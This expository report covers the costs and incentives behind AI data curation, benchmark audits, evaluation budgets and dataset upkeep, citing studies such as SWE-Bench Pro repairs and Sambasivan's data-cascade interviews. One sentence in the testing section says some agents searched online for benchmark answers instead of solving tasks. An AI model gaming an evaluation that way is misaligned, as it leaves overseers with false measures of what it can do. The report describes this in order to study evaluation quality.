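Checking every benchmark question by hand takes a lot of work, as Truong points out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* about MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. AI has greatly reduced this work, mostly by identifying questions for people to check.

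For each task, Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in one call each, whether every correct fix that a competent programmer might write from the description would pass the tests. The models saw the description and the tests but not the original fix. One task in Verified is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require it to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the task doesn't mention, so a programmer who fixed the crash by returning the date as entered would fail.

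The method flagged a task only if both models did. On tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had set aside for checking, it caught 89% of those that people had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 18% of the fine tasks. The tasks set aside were mostly clear cases on which human reviewers had agreed, so the method is probably less accurate on doubtful ones.

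Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, though some may still have been wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad solutions through. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had objected to, 29% of the solutions that had failed those tests passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the original tests were unfair.

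Other automatic methods miss more flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in how models divide their confidence among the answer options. Of the nine MMLU questions in the comparison that experts had called flawed, these signals caught only two to four (22% to 44%). The paper recommends using the signals only to choose which questions people should review first.

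To repair Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that AI-led audits had flagged in the last round, or about two hours per task. At that rate, going through all 731 tasks would have taken nearly 1,500 hours. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of those false alarms were claims that the instructions revealed the solution, which Dan and colleagues found to be the least reliable kind of flag.

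People also found faults that the AI had missed. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. Of the 119 repairs in which Dan and colleagues added missing requirements, 94 came from their final pass over every task before release, and only 25 came from flags that the engineers had confirmed.

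## What is spent now on data, testing and upkeep

The last round of repairs to SWE-Bench Pro amounted to about ten weeks' work for one engineer. AI developers now buy this kind of human work on a far larger scale, mostly to train models. Figures from 2025 and 2026 show a lot of money going into data and much less into independent testing, but hardly anyone publishes what upkeep costs.

### What developers pay for data

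Developers used to hire people mainly to label pictures or rate a chatbot's answers, but they now want specialist knowledge too. A model can learn to code by trial and error because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields consists of, according to iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

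One of these workers, who used the name Katya, wrote questions that someone might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Like the hidden tests in SWE-bench, the list lets a developer score any new answer the model writes.

Developers also buy practice environments, such as a copy of an online shop where a model can try to process a refund thousands of times without touching real money. The supplier has to build the copy, devise the tasks, and write a program that decides whether the model succeeded. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year, though actual spending may have been quite different.

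Chinese developers pay high prices too. People in the industry told Huang and Wang (*AI 数据公司凶猛*, 2026) that one record of how a user behaved in an app could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), so 10,000 records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. A record of every step in a work task could cost around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

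In the best-known deal, Meta paid about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a labelling company, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. But Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work as part of the deal, so it is unclear how much of the price was for data. Reuters gave a more useful figure that month, reporting that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year for labelled data and was preparing to leave now that a competitor owned nearly half the company.

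Suppliers' revenue is better evidence of spending than their valuations, which depend on what investors expect. The valuation of AfterQuery, another supplier, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026). Reuters reported that Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale $870 million. Mercor, the company that hired Katya, started in 2023 as a recruitment service and switched to data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% came from developers of large models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026).

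The claim of underinvestment is no longer true of data in general. The leading developers spend a great deal on data that makes their models more capable, and the amount is rising fast. It is less clear how much they pay to have that data checked, and heavy spending on data does not guarantee that it is curated well. Huang and Wang report that some developers found the data they had bought to be a mess and stopped using the suppliers. They also repeat rumours that experts have put their names to machine-written data.

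### What the workers earn

Pay for data work varies widely. Published rates in 2023 ranged from about $1 to $50 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be around $410 million for the first half of 2026. The company says that some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If the number was similar in the spring, they earned an average of roughly $525 a week each. At $45 an hour, that is less than 12 hours' work, so for most of them the job is probably part-time or irregular.

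Katya's project, for example, stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the workers that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

These working conditions could also affect the data. XCON's specialists supplied the conditions missing from its rules once they saw what the program had done without them. Katya never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for, so she had no such chance to see what she had left out. Someone who gets only two days of work on a project before it ends also has little time to get good at it. Neither point proves that the data was poor, since other people reviewed it. Comparing the error rates of steady and casual workers would be more informative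 than stories like hers.

### Paying the writers of training text

Developers got most of the text in their training data for nothing, by copying it from the internet. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, worked out what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount again:

cost = number of words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

One estimate is based on people writing 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves no time to think, and earning $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At these rates, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion.

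Kandpal and Raffel applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Three of the ten companies they looked at would have had to pay their writers more than a year's revenue.

The rates are deliberately low. Under the formula, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to replace, though its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. But the cost of replacing text may be far more than the text is worth to a developer. Nobody would commission a trillion words of average web pages to train a model. The writers also finished their work long ago, so paying them now would not correct any mistakes in it. Kandpal and Raffel make a good case that the industry depends on an enormous amount of unpaid work,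 which may be unfair, but this is a separate problem from underinvestment in curation.

Unpaid writers might write less in future. In *Market Design for AI* (2026), Dai, Farboodi and colleagues analyse this with an economic model. If AI companies can take text for free and sell answers that replace it, people have less reason to write anything good. They cite Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which lost much of its traffic after ChatGPT came out.

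Even strong legal rights for writers don't solve the problem in this model. A large AI company has enough market power to pay writers less than it would take to get the best amount of work from them, and it underpays the most original writers the most because it prefers typical data. This would be underinvestment in the strict sense, but the paper derives it from assumptions about how the market works and does not estimate its size.

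### Who pays for testing

Running a benchmark is cheap compared with training a model. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. They also used a language model to help read the records of what the agents had done, and found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

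A large developer can easily afford $40,000, but that is a lot for a university group. Doing every run five times, to separate real differences from luck, would cost $200,000. Longer tasks also make each run more expensive, and developers keep releasing new models to test.

Outside evaluators have modest budgets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says its funding is £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to get up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, announced in 2024 that it would receive $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. Even if METR spent all of that in one year, the three annual budgets together would be less than a fifth of what Mercor took in during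 six months.

The British and American figures aren't fully comparable, because the British institute also funds outside research and the American one can draw on the staff of the standards agency it belongs to. More importantly, developers do most of the testing of their own models and rarely publish what it costs. They could be spending many times the outside evaluators' budgets. Those budgets do show how little money there is for testing by people who don't work for the developer.

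Independent testing matters because a developer's own tests can miss the same problems the developer does, as Epic's did with its sepsis model. But more money for these three organizations would not have helped the hospitals using that model much, because the government institutes concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and METR on what the most advanced models can do by themselves. A city with a faulty chatbot or a hospital with a doubtful prediction model still has to find its own evaluator.

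### Keeping shared resources alive

Companies seldom report maintenance spending separately, so the best place to look for it is in free, widely used datasets, leaderboards and software.

Papers with Code was a free website that matched research papers with their code. It also kept tables of the best scores on thousands of benchmarks, which made it the easiest place to see how well the latest methods did on a task. Researchers started it in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, took it over a year later. Meta closed it in July 2025, and old links then led to a GitHub page. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened a replacement that listed popular papers with their code but did not continue the score tables at launch. Anyone could still download a copy of the old tables, but they were going out of date.

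Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people could have kept the site going for $1.5 million a year, or $300,000 each. Suppose also that it would have saved 100,000 researchers an hour each per year, and that an hour of their time is worth $50. The benefit would have been $5 million a year, so somebody should have paid for it. Meta would have received only a small part of that benefit, though it could have afforded the cost, having spent nearly ten thousand times as much on its share of Scale the month before.

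The real benefit might have been smaller, because many of the tables covered old benchmarks on which the best models no longer differed much. Closing a leaderboard can be the right decision. Hugging Face had retired one in March 2025, after ranking more than 13,000 models, partly because it feared that people would keep tuning models for tests that had stopped being relevant. The clearer mistake with Papers with Code was closing it before anyone had taken over the useful parts.

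Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied billions of web pages that anyone can use, and developers have trained many language models on them. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that one family's foundation had paid for nearly all of its work for about 15 years, until OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each in 2023. That amount from one company would buy about 170 records of people doing office tasks at the top price that Huang and Wang report.

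Some shared resources have steadier support. The UK institute maintains Inspect, free evaluation software that other organizations also use. LMArena, which runs the public votes in Chatbot Arena, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks, which gives its leaderboard a secure income but also gives LMArena a reason to keep those companies happy.

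Weaknesses in shared software can harm the companies that use it. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which attackers get into a company through software or services from a supplier. Huang and Wang report that four terabytes of data leaked. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Better upkeep of the supplier's software might have prevented the attack, but even well-maintained software gets attacked.

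### The comparison with computing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan roughly $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. In June 2026 Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or about $1 for every $370 of that capital spending. Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of future spending on computing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). All testing budgets look very small by comparison.

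The comparison is poor in several ways. A data centre lasts for years, whereas a developer buys data and tests continually. Much of the computing serves customers, many of whom use it for something other than AI. Most of Mercor's revenue comes from companies other than the four with the largest building plans.

Even a perfect comparison would not show whether a developer spends too little, because the right amount to spend on one input depends on the return on the next dollar spent on it, not on the price of another input. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing and $5 million on checking its data. If another $1 million of checking would prevent $300,000 worth of harm, the checking budget is already large enough, although it is only 0.5% of the computing budget. If the extra $1 million would prevent $3 million of harm, the budget is too small, and the same would be true if it were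 already $500 million.

Huang and Wang report that some developers have begun to measure that return by training a model with and without a purchased dataset and comparing the improvement with the price. This is the right experiment, but the companies keep the results private, and it detects only improvements that their own tests can measure.

Published experiments suggest that the return on data spending depends heavily on the kind of work it pays for. On ImageNet, adding more images of the same kind eventually did almost nothing for accuracy, but improving the labels still helped. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, collected results from studies that trained models on only part of ImageNet. Two methods for choosing the images could leave out 25% to 30% of the training set with no loss of accuracy.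 That is at least 320,000 images, each of which about ten people had judged. Beyer and colleagues, by contrast, made models slightly more accurate by removing images with doubtful labels.

ImageNet's builders could hardly have known which images to leave out, because the methods for choosing them generally need a model already trained on the data. Leaving images out saves energy later, when other people train on the dataset. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models on ImageNet from scratch about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025, using 5.46 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Leaving out a quarter of the images would have saved about 1.4 gigawatt-hours if electricity use falls in proportion. But choosing the images also takes energy, and only one of the ten selection methods that Wilson and colleagues checked had been published with a measurement of the energy saved.

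The SWE-Bench Pro case suggests how much testing can return. Reviewing 50 random tasks would have taken about 100 hours and cost OpenAI $20,000 at $200 an hour (a guess), and the company would have known how bad the benchmark was before recommending it. The review would probably have been worth the money under any plausible estimate of the harm. Evidence like this is much stronger than a ratio of spending to computing costs, but it exists only for particular jobs, and nobody has enough of it to say whether the industry as a whole spends too little on data or testing.

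### Handing curation to AI agents

The right amount of curation also depends on its price, which could fall a lot if AI could do it. AI models already help people find faulty benchmark questions. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could also choose training data.

The researchers gave each agent a pool of 665,000 examples for teaching a model to answer questions about images, and asked it to pick the best 10,000. The agent could look through the pool and write a program to select examples. The researchers' system then trained the model on the selection and reported the model's scores on eight benchmarks, and the agent tried again, up to ten times. The agent could not change the model, the training method or the tests, and an automatic check rejected any selection that contained the test questions.

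| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8 |
| At random, average of ten tries | 31.9 |
| At random, best of ten tries | 32.5 |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

With 1.5% of the data, Claude Code got 59% of the improvement that the full set brings. That is impressive, but its 0.4-point lead over ICONS may not mean much. Each agent's result was its best score from ten tries, and the table shows that taking the best of ten adds 0.6 points even with random selection. If ICONS had only one try, luck could account for the whole lead.

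The agents were less good at research. They mostly adjusted whatever had worked before, for example by taking a few hundred more examples from one source and fewer from another. Kang and colleagues describe a session in which only two of ten tries used a new kind of method. Giving the agents a list of strategies or a stack of papers didn't change this, but requiring them to cite, implement and adapt a published method on every try did. Under that rule, an agent combined two ideas, picking examples that were difficult for the model and filtering out those that were probably noise. Its selection beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

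This automates only one part of curation. The agents chose among examples that people had already collected, and they judged each choice by its effect on benchmark scores. They could not check whether the answers in the pool were true. If a benchmark contains wrong answers, such an agent may select training data with the same mistakes. Somebody still has to pay for correct tests, which become more valuable when software can try dozens of selections and keep the one that scores best. Kang and colleagues found that scores were still rising after 50 tries.

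### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can also delay a model to make time for careful work. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it takes a large share of the computing. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

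Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It was also more than investors might have expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the company would not slow down unless its competitors did too.

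The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the six-week delay will do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, an estimate the group considers slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model for research on making models more capable. In the group's model, keeping this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would add about two weeks to the time before AI can do all AI research by itself, a larger effect than that of the single six-week delay.

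Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week pause may lose a company a good part of its lead and still barely change when dangerous systems arrive. Neither number measures how useful the pause was. If Anthropic uses the time to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the weights, the pause could be worthwhile even if it slowed nothing down. If the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have been busy with later stages of training anyway, as a reader suggested in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the pause barely set it back and may have achieved little. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they may be able to find out how it used the time.

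## Why the work is put off: evidence on incentives

A six-week delay for security and alignment work was unusual enough to make news. Critics say developers more often agree that such work matters but put it off, because the people who decide get more credit or money for other things.

### What the builders left out

In the early 1990s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied a laboratory that built expert systems. Her essay collection *Studying Those Who Study Us*, published after her death in 1997, examines what the designers of such software assumed about its users and about knowledge itself. She watched people at work, which matters here because people describe their jobs selectively. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) quotes her remark that what people think they should do, what they report doing and what an outsider sees them do "may all differ somewhat".

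Forsythe argued that the builders worked hard to make the specialists' knowledge explicit but took no account of their own large part in selecting and interpreting it. She found that the finished systems reflected their builders' interests and perspectives. At Digital, too, the exceptions added to XCON depended on which questions McDermott thought to ask.

Builders who don't think of selecting knowledge as work are unlikely to set aside time to check what they selected or record why they selected it. These tasks would then be neglected without anyone intending or benefiting from it. But this is one observer's interpretation of how a small group saw their job, and it provides little evidence about how their employers rewarded them.

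Engdahl's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Pixels and Weights*, describes something similar in laboratories that build computer vision systems. Part of it follows the making of a benchmark of everyday activities. The researchers had to decide which activities to include, how to turn them into data, how to label them and how to score models on them. Keeping everyone cooperating on each of these standards took further, "less-visible" work. The thesis suggests that the switch from rules to learning did not eliminate this work, though it doesn't argue that anyone underinvested in it.

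### Fifty-three interviews about data

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 53 AI practitioners for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), speaking to each for about 75 minutes between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, ten in Nigeria, two in Kenya, and one each in Uganda and Ghana. They were applying AI where mistakes could hurt people or wildlife, such as diagnosing cancer, detecting landslides or predicting where poachers would strike. More than half worked at startups.

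The researchers were looking for data cascades, chains of failures that start with bad data. Of the participants, 92% (49 people) had experienced at least one, and 45.3% (24 people) had experienced two or more. The researchers grouped the cascades under four causes, and one person could report several.

| Cause | All 53 | India | African countries | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions that the system could not handle | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
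| Too little knowledge of the subject the AI was for | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

In a wildlife project in India, a lack of subject knowledge led a team to release a faulty model. The model predicted where poachers would attack, but after its release the rangers who patrolled the area told the team that the predictions were wrong. Most past attacks were missing from the data. If the rangers had followed the model, they might have crowded into a few places and left others open to poachers. The team could have learned this from the rangers before training the model, but practitioners in the study mostly brought in people with subject knowledge to collect data or to help after something had gone wrong.

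Incentives conflicted mainly between AI teams and the people who gathered data for them. Nurses, farmers and rangers often had to collect data on top of their ordinary jobs, for little or no extra pay. An American conservation researcher needed a location every five minutes, but the people carrying the tracking app often forgot to change a setting and recorded one every hour, which made the data useless. In one project in India, 25% to 30% of the medical recordings were too short to analyse because the doctors didn't want to run the test for the ten minutes required.

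The regional differences fit this explanation. American participants mostly started from existing data, such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of the others had to collect their own with local partners. Eight of the 14 people in the African group reported conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 Americans. But the groups were small, and the projects differed in many other ways.

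A medical robotics team in the US lost four months of data because of poor documentation, after collaborators reorganised the data without understanding what it was for.

### From a moved camera to a failed system

Participants who worked on road safety in India said their system could stop detecting traffic violations if the weather moved a camera even slightly. As a simplified, invented example, suppose a team trains a model on footage from cameras pointed at a junction, and the software records a violation when a car crosses a certain line in the picture while the light is red. Wind then tilts one camera by two degrees. The painted line on the road now appears lower in the picture, but the software still uses the old position, so it misses some offenders and accuses some drivers who stopped in time.

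The model's pre-release test score is still excellent because all the test footage was recorded before the wind tilted the camera. When complaints arrive, the engineers may suspect the model first and retrain it, perhaps on footage from the tilted camera, which would be inconsistent with the earlier data. A participant said that ten different data sources might have changed. Someone has to check them until they find the camera.

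In another of the study's examples, developers of models that detect eye disease trained them on very clean images to get high performance, and the models then failed on images with small specks of dust. The developers' incentives contributed directly to this failure, because clean images raise the score that colleagues and customers see. A few practitioners deliberately added noisy images to their training data, which made their models more robust.

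These physical cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. A few teams checked their data sources regularly and retrained when something changed. But the most common cause in the table is not by itself evidence about incentives, because cameras also move in places where people have strong incentives to maintain them.

### What the percentages can support

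The definition behind the 92% figure covers everything from wasted effort to harm to patients, and people who have worked in a field for four or five years will usually remember something that went wrong with their data. A survey that asked builders about problems with building materials would probably get a similar number. The figure is therefore not the share of AI projects that fail because of their data, and it does not show that 92% of teams spent too little.

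Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and told them the purpose of the study beforehand, so people with a story about bad data may have been more willing to take part. Because of the pandemic, the researchers could not watch anyone work and had only the participants' own accounts, to which Forsythe's warning applies.

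The study's most serious gap is that it has no comparison group. It concludes that the cascades were often avoidable, but it includes no similar projects that spent more on data from the start. The interviews are much better evidence of how neglect happens than of how common it is or how much harm it does.

### Credit for models and credit for data

The study's title quotes a participant in India who worked on healthcare. Participants described working on models as the way to gain prestige and advance, since papers about models earned citations, which helped them get jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. This is the usual career explanation, and it is plausible, but Sambasivan and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 participants made the complaint. The 32.1% in the table refers to conflicts with nurses, farmers and other partners, so it doesn't measure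 how much career incentives are to blame.

ImageNet is a counterexample, since the paper about it became one of the most cited in the field. Self-driving datasets help explain how both can be true. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 that presented new driving data from real roads, covering nearly 50 countries. Universities and other research groups had collected many of these datasets themselves, which meant calibrating the sensors on their cars and labelling the recordings.

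So hundreds of teams wanted to do the data work, or at least the part that ends in a publication. But a few of the datasets received the vast majority of citations, while hundreds got few or none. Most research still relies on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. Researchers recorded KITTI in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and the three datasets together cover only a handful of cities.

Researchers have a good reason to choose famous datasets. If they test a new method on KITTI, reviewers understand the score and can compare it with many earlier ones. If they use a little-known dataset from India, they have to write software to read the files and run other people's methods on the data, and a reviewer may still ask for the KITTI results. ImageNet's users had the same trouble with corrected labels. Even a researcher who thinks the standard data is too narrow can be worse off if no one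 else stops using it.

Yoo and colleagues looked for signs that the neglected datasets are useful. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent model that plans a car's movements, on data from India and from bad weather in northern Europe, without training it on either. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give priority to. SAM3, a general model that picks out objects in images, missed some regional types of emergency vehicle. These are individual examples without error rates, and the paper calls them qualitative. They show that the data can expose faults, but not whether it does so often enough to be worth the effort of using it.

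Some of the neglect may be sensible, because many of the datasets are far smaller than the standard ones or have labels too sparse for predicting where a car will go next. Yoo and colleagues think low use rarely reflects a lack of value, but they are arguing for a shared platform that would combine such data. Citations are also only a rough measure of use.

Their evidence on upkeep is more persuasive. Download links break, hosting payments run out, and the scoring software stops working with newer versions of other programs. Fixing these problems falls almost entirely to the original creators, who are often students about to graduate or researchers whose grants are about to end. As with ImageNet, no single user has much reason to help. As links break, people turn to the few datasets that still work, which then become even more dominant.

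This suggests a narrower version of the career explanation. Researchers do get academic credit for releasing new datasets, and sometimes it makes their careers. They get credit much less often for repairing an old dataset, merging ten small ones, or writing instructions that would let a stranger use the data.

### Quality that a customer can't see

Outside universities, customers fund the work. Participants in Sambasivan and colleagues' study found it hard to persuade clients and funders to pay for good data collection and labelling, particularly in India and the African countries, where budgets were tight. Clients expected "magic", the participants' word for high performance with little thought for what it depended on. Some developers responded by tuning their models to do well in demonstrations.

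In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why careful sellers can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose two companies sell models that detect eye disease. One spends 30 more on checking its images and charges 130, while the other charges 100. On the clean images in the sales demonstration, both models are right 95% of the time. A clinic that can't see any other difference will buy the cheaper model, and the careful company will have to stop the extra checking or lose its customers. If the company could prove its model was better, both it and the clinic might prefer a sale at 130.

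Developers often can't see the quality of their data either. They usually judge it by the accuracy of the finished model, which can be very misleading. If most poaching attacks are missing from the records, the test data has the same gaps, so a model can predict the recorded attacks almost perfectly and still send rangers to the wrong places. Sambasivan and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of how faithfully a dataset represents what it is supposed to describe.

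Gaps in training make this worse. Participants said their courses used small, clean datasets and taught them about models, but hardly anything about collecting data, instructing the people who label it, or dealing with errors in it. An engineer who has never learned to look for missing attacks may neglect them even without a bad incentive. A course might help that engineer, but better pay or more academic credit would do little.

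### How a loss of 400 becomes 83

Suppose that some upkeep would cost 100 now and prevent a loss of 400 in two years. The units could be thousands of dollars. People and companies usually count a future loss for less than a present one, partly because they could invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate *r*, a loss in *t* years is worth

loss / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. At 20% a year, 400 in two years is worth 400 / 1.2², or about 278. That is far more than the 100 the upkeep costs, so somebody should pay for it.

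But suppose the team that would have to do the upkeep bears only 30% of the loss, and customers or the public bear the rest. The team's share of the 278 loss is about 83, which is less than the 100 that upkeep would cost. The team therefore declines to do it, and everyone together is worse off by 178.

The team puts off the work only because the loss is both delayed and shared. If the team bore the whole loss, it would value that loss at 278 today and do the work despite the two-year wait. If the loss were immediate, the team's 30% share would be 120, and it would also do the work. If the loss were one year away, its share would be worth exactly 100, and it would be indifferent. A team like this would therefore be most likely to ignore the data cascades that took two or three years to appear, even if it understood the risk perfectly.

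The person who decides may give later losses even less weight than the team does. A doctoral student who releases a dataset and graduates the next summer bears almost none of the loss from a broken link two years later. The same is true of a manager who expects to have changed jobs by then.

The people who collect data also face this problem, because they do work that benefits somebody else. The founder of an Indian health startup recounted a conversation with a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month and had stopped making the effort to collect good data because the salary was the same either way. This is a second-hand story about one person, but it is closer to a test of the incentive claim than most of the evidence, because the quality of the work changed and the worker gave the lack of reward as the reason.

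### When waiting makes sense

Delay can also be the right choice with the same numbers. Suppose the team would bear the whole loss, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will still be using the system in two years. The expected loss is 30% of 278, which is again about 83. The team still declines to do the upkeep, but this time it is right, because the total cost of the upkeep would exceed its total benefit.

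An outsider who saw only that both teams had skipped the work could not tell them apart without knowing how likely the system was to survive and who would bear the consequences if it failed. Few of the accounts that blame incentives include this information. It matters a great deal for Sambasivan and colleagues' sample, in which 28 of the 53 people worked at startups. Many of their projects were meant to find out whether an idea worked at all. A founder who spends the whole budget on careful data before knowing this may make a worse mistake than one who moves too fast. This reasoning no longer applies once people depend on the prototype, and teams can easily miss when that happens.

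Methods can also change so fast that careful work on the old ones loses its value, as Sutton argued about hand-written knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*. This is a better excuse for neglecting rules or software than for neglecting data, which often outlasts the methods. Researchers have replaced the models of 2012 many times, but most still use the ImageNet labels from that year.

Better tools may make the work cheaper later. If the upkeep in the example costs 100 today but would cost 40 in a year, and doing it then would still prevent the loss, waiting cuts the cost to about 33 in today's money. AI has already made it much cheaper to find faulty benchmark questions, so anyone who put off a complete check of a large benchmark in 2023 and did it with AI help in 2026 probably saved a lot of specialists' time. But in the meantime, other people had to rely on the faulty scores.

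Whether to wait depends on whether anyone can still do the work later. A wrong label on a photograph can still be corrected in five years, when doing so may cost almost nothing. But a survey of farmers or an underwater expedition may happen only once, and better software can't recover what nobody wrote down at the time. Two American interviewees had such a chance to collect data in a rare part of the ocean near the Nordic countries. They planned the collection and took detailed notes, even recording when they stopped for lunch. When they found a problem in the data, the note about lunch let them work out what had happened and save a large part of the dataset.

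Such notes take a few minutes to write, so fast progress and the chance of failure are weak excuses for leaving them out. The same goes for recording where images came from and who labelled them. Waiting to relabel a million photographs is much more reasonable.

### Remedies so far

Small changes in how teams treat the people who collect data seem to have worked, by the developers' own accounts. A health researcher in India showed field partners the quality of their data as they entered it, and said that quality improved. The partners learned of mistakes sooner, while they could still correct them. Other participants thought it would have helped to tell their partners more about the project's purpose.

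Paying people more had mixed results. Some teams that offered generous payments got too many samples of some kinds, which skewed the data. In a few projects, field workers made up data, either because they weren't paid to collect it or because they were paid by the task. Paying for the amount of data doesn't reward accuracy, and a team that can't tell good data from bad will have trouble rewarding it.

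The main experiment in changing academic credit began in 2021, when NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. The track has accepted well over a hundred papers a year, giving dataset builders credit through publication at a leading conference. But a publication rewards the release of a dataset, and the 647 driving papers suggest that a shortage of new datasets was not the main problem, at least in that field. Five years after the track opened, Yoo and colleagues still describe datasets as one-time products that their creators can't maintain. Driving researchers publish in many other places, so this is only a weak test of what the track has achieved.

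The track also asked authors to document their data and explain how they would host and maintain it. Such rules probably help with documentation, since an author can supply it before publication and a reviewer can read it. But a maintenance plan is a promise about the years after publication, when the conference can no longer enforce it. It would be easy to check whether authors keep these promises. Someone could try to download each dataset from 2021, run its software and report an error to its creators. Comparing the results with those for datasets of the same age from conferences without such a rule would give a fair idea of the rule's effect.

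Funders have more power, because they can pay for work as well as demand it. In the worked example, a grant of 20 towards the cost would lower the team's share to 80, and the team would then do upkeep worth 278 to everyone. DARPA's speech programme, which paid for both shared data and regular tests, is still the best example of a funder that changed how a whole field worked. Most requirements are weaker. The US National Science Foundation has required a data management plan with grant applications since 2011, but a plan doesn't provide money to fix a broken link after the grant ends. Yoo and colleagues want the whole field to share that work through a common platform, where a group could contribute some labels or a repair without producing an entire dataset. They have built an early version, but it is too soon to judge it by results.

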